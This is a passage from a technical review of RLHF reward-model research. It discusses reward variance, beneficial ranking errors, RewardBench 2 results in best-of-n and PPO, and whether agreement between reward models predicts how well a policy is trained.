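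Larger updates may explain part of this gain. With eight responses, the evenly spaced advantages are typically 31% larger than GRPO's, and Choi and colleagues link their method's larger gradients to a faster rise in KL divergence. Multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1.31 would be a useful control.

### Accurate rewards that train slowly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still give a policy a weak training signal. Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad response equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and −1, and another scores them 0.01 and −0.01. Without reward standardization, the training signal from the second model is 100 times weaker.

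In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze this effect through reward variance, the variance of the rewards for responses that the policy samples for one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to (reward variance)^(−1/3), so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger.

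A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly, while one that orders almost every pair wrongly can train it quickly if it scores one good response far above all the others. The reward variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly. This does not apply to best-of-n sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

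Some of the proofs assume a very simple policy and exact gradients, so the team also ran experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using ArmoRM's score as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and UltraFeedback responses, all labeled by ArmoRM, and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring the variance.

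| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

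The compressed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, one trained reward model did better than ArmoRM. With longer training, the gains from the trained models leveled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall.

After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

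These correlations come from only six reward models. The Spearman correlation for variance was 0.71, and six unrelated pairs of values would give a correlation at least that far from zero about 14% of the time. The five trained models rank in the same order on variance as on accuracy on the policy's responses, so comparing them can't show which of the two matters. The evidence that variance itself matters comes mainly from the two versions of ArmoRM.

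High variance doesn't guarantee a better-trained policy either. In a second experiment with four released reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own reward for every policy, but not the largest gains in true reward, because it was too inaccurate.

Razin and colleagues suggest that using several reward models lowers the risk that the reward will barely vary between responses. But averaging the models' scores also shrinks the gaps between responses on which the models disagree. If five models' scores have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.76, the value that fitted the T5 models, their average has 81% of a single model's variance. GRPO's standardization would undo this reduction if it were the same for every response.

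### Errors that speed up training

Some ranking errors can help a policy learn. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a simple policy with one adjustable number per response, which grows at the rate

p(r − V),

where p is the response's current probability, r is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and the rest have a reward of −1. Then V is −0.62. The best response's number grows at a rate of 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.284, so the policy moves toward the mediocre response first. It can stay there for a long time, because the gradient almost vanishes once one response has nearly all the probability.

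If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, V falls to −0.98. The rates become 0.020 for the best response and −0.004 for the mediocre one, so the policy moves straight toward the best response. The mistake lowers the reward model's accuracy but speeds up training. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start.

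Other errors make almost no difference, such as a wrong score for a response that the policy rarely writes. The same is usually true of a wrong score that is below the policy's average reward, because training discourages the response anyway.

### The same reward models in best-of-n and PPO

*RewardBench 2* tested whether its scores predict results in both uses. For best-of-n, 113 reward models each chose from 16 responses by Tulu 3 8B SFT to each prompt from seven benchmarks. A reward model's average result on these benchmarks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with its *RewardBench 2* score. A high correlation was easier to get because the reward models varied widely in quality and the policy was fairly weak, chosen so that its responses would vary.

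They then used each of 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. The table gives the range for each group. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | *RewardBench 2* score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
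|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Tulu, with Tulu preference data included | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| From Tulu, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| From Tulu, with Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

A very low test score predicted a poor policy, but above that level the score was of little use for predicting policy quality. Among the nine models in the first row, scores differed by almost 19 points but PPO results by only 1.2, and the correlation between them was −0.26. The correlation over all 17 models was 0.72, but without the three deliberately poor ones it was −0.72.

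The contrast is sharpest for the three reward models in the Llama row, which had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results of all 17 but improved the policy by at most 2.3 points in PPO. One of them used only Tulu preference data, and its policy scored 56.4. Policies trained with the six Tulu-based reward models that used the same data averaged 60.1, so starting from Llama instead of Tulu lowered the score by about 3.7 points. Switching a Tulu-based model from Tulu data to only Skywork data lowered it by about 2.3. The Llama and Tulu models come from the same pretrained model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the mismatch.

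Poor ranking of the policy's initial responses is an unlikely cause, because the Llama-based reward models did best at choosing among that same policy's responses in best-of-16. The cause could be the gaps between their scores, or how they score the new kinds of text that PPO leads the policy to write. The prompts also differed between the two tests. Measuring reward variance and accuracy at several points during PPO would help distinguish these explanations.

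The researchers recommend using a high-scoring reward model's training recipe, starting from one's own policy, instead of using the released model. That seems sensible for PPO, although only five of the 17 reward models had a mismatch. The other benchmarks they checked, including the original *RewardBench* and *RM-Bench*, had the same limitation.

### Three studies from 2024

Earlier work had already raised doubts about whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 policies to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The reward models were checkpoints from different stages of training, with accuracies from 44% to 77%. In each task, a moderately accurate checkpoint produced the best policy.

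This is weak evidence that high accuracy harms the policy. The reward models that scored the policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, hardly better than the best checkpoints being tested. Also, when many checkpoints give similar, noisy results, the checkpoint with the best result will seldom be the most accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest that overfitting is the cause, but they didn't vary accuracy separately from how long the reward model was trained.

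Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the trained policies. Nine reward models each ranked 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the team made DPO pairs from the top response and a randomly chosen lower-ranked one. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each reward model's pairs and collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. Five of the nine policies scored above the starting model, and four scored slightly below it.

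Accuracy on human preference pairs was the best predictor of policy quality, and the paper reports a correlation of 0.77 for its evaluations. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures, which makes a high correlation for the best one more likely by chance. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted policy quality better than its average score did. *RewardBench* scores correlated negatively with the votes, but the team had picked reward models that already did well on that benchmark, so their scores varied little.

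DPO doesn't use the size of the gaps between scores, so reward variance can't explain that negative correlation. A benchmark can also fail to predict policy quality because its prompts and responses differ from those used in training.

The third study, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), used ten reward models that started from the same Llama 3 model and differed in how many of their training labels were reversed. Each model in turn served as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, the researchers compared the gain from optimizing the other model's reward with the gain from optimizing the true one. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The 90 combinations reuse the same ten reward models, so they provide much less information than 90 separate experiments.

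The reward model's accuracy predicted PPO results better when the test compared top responses with middling ones, and best-of-n results better when it compared middling responses with poor ones. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO moves the policy further toward high-reward responses, so errors among the best responses matter more.

### Agreement as a predictor

In that last study, the true reward was another reward model, so "accuracy" was the pairwise agreement between two reward models. The results therefore show that agreement can predict how well training on one model's reward raises the other's reward. Kendall's tau over five responses per prompt was only a slightly better predictor than agreement on a single pair (correlations of 0.69 and 0.64 for PPO).

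The link was much weaker with a more varied group of reward models. Shang and colleagues trained four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. ArmoRM again served as the true reward, so accuracy meant agreement with ArmoRM. The correlation between accuracy and the improvement in ArmoRM's score stayed below 0.4 for every policy and was sometimes negative.

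They also tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a ranking error if the rejected responses score below the policy's average reward. It usually predicted better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. With 13 reward models, a Spearman correlation of 0.4 could easily arise by chance. The reward models in the 2024 study differed mainly in label noise, while these 13 came from a range of released models. Differences in reward variance and in how well the models matched the policy could therefore have hidden the effect of agreement.

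For judges that write out their reasoning, agreement on the reasons may be more informative than agreement on the verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. A Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B.

The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check the judges' explanations against it. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. This could explain the collapse, since a policy can exploit a judge that prefers the right response because of its bullet points. But comparing two judges isn't enough to establish the link, and the measure favors judges that reason like Gemini, whose own mismatch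 rate was under 6% on all three benchmarks.

Better test data may also help. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

None of these studies tests whether a reward model's agreement with several others predicts policy quality better than its accuracy on human labels does. A direct test would train a separate policy with each of many reward models, have people judge the results, and compare how well the two measures predict those judgments. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 between one measure and policy quality would require about 47 reward models, and telling two similar predictors apart would probably require more.
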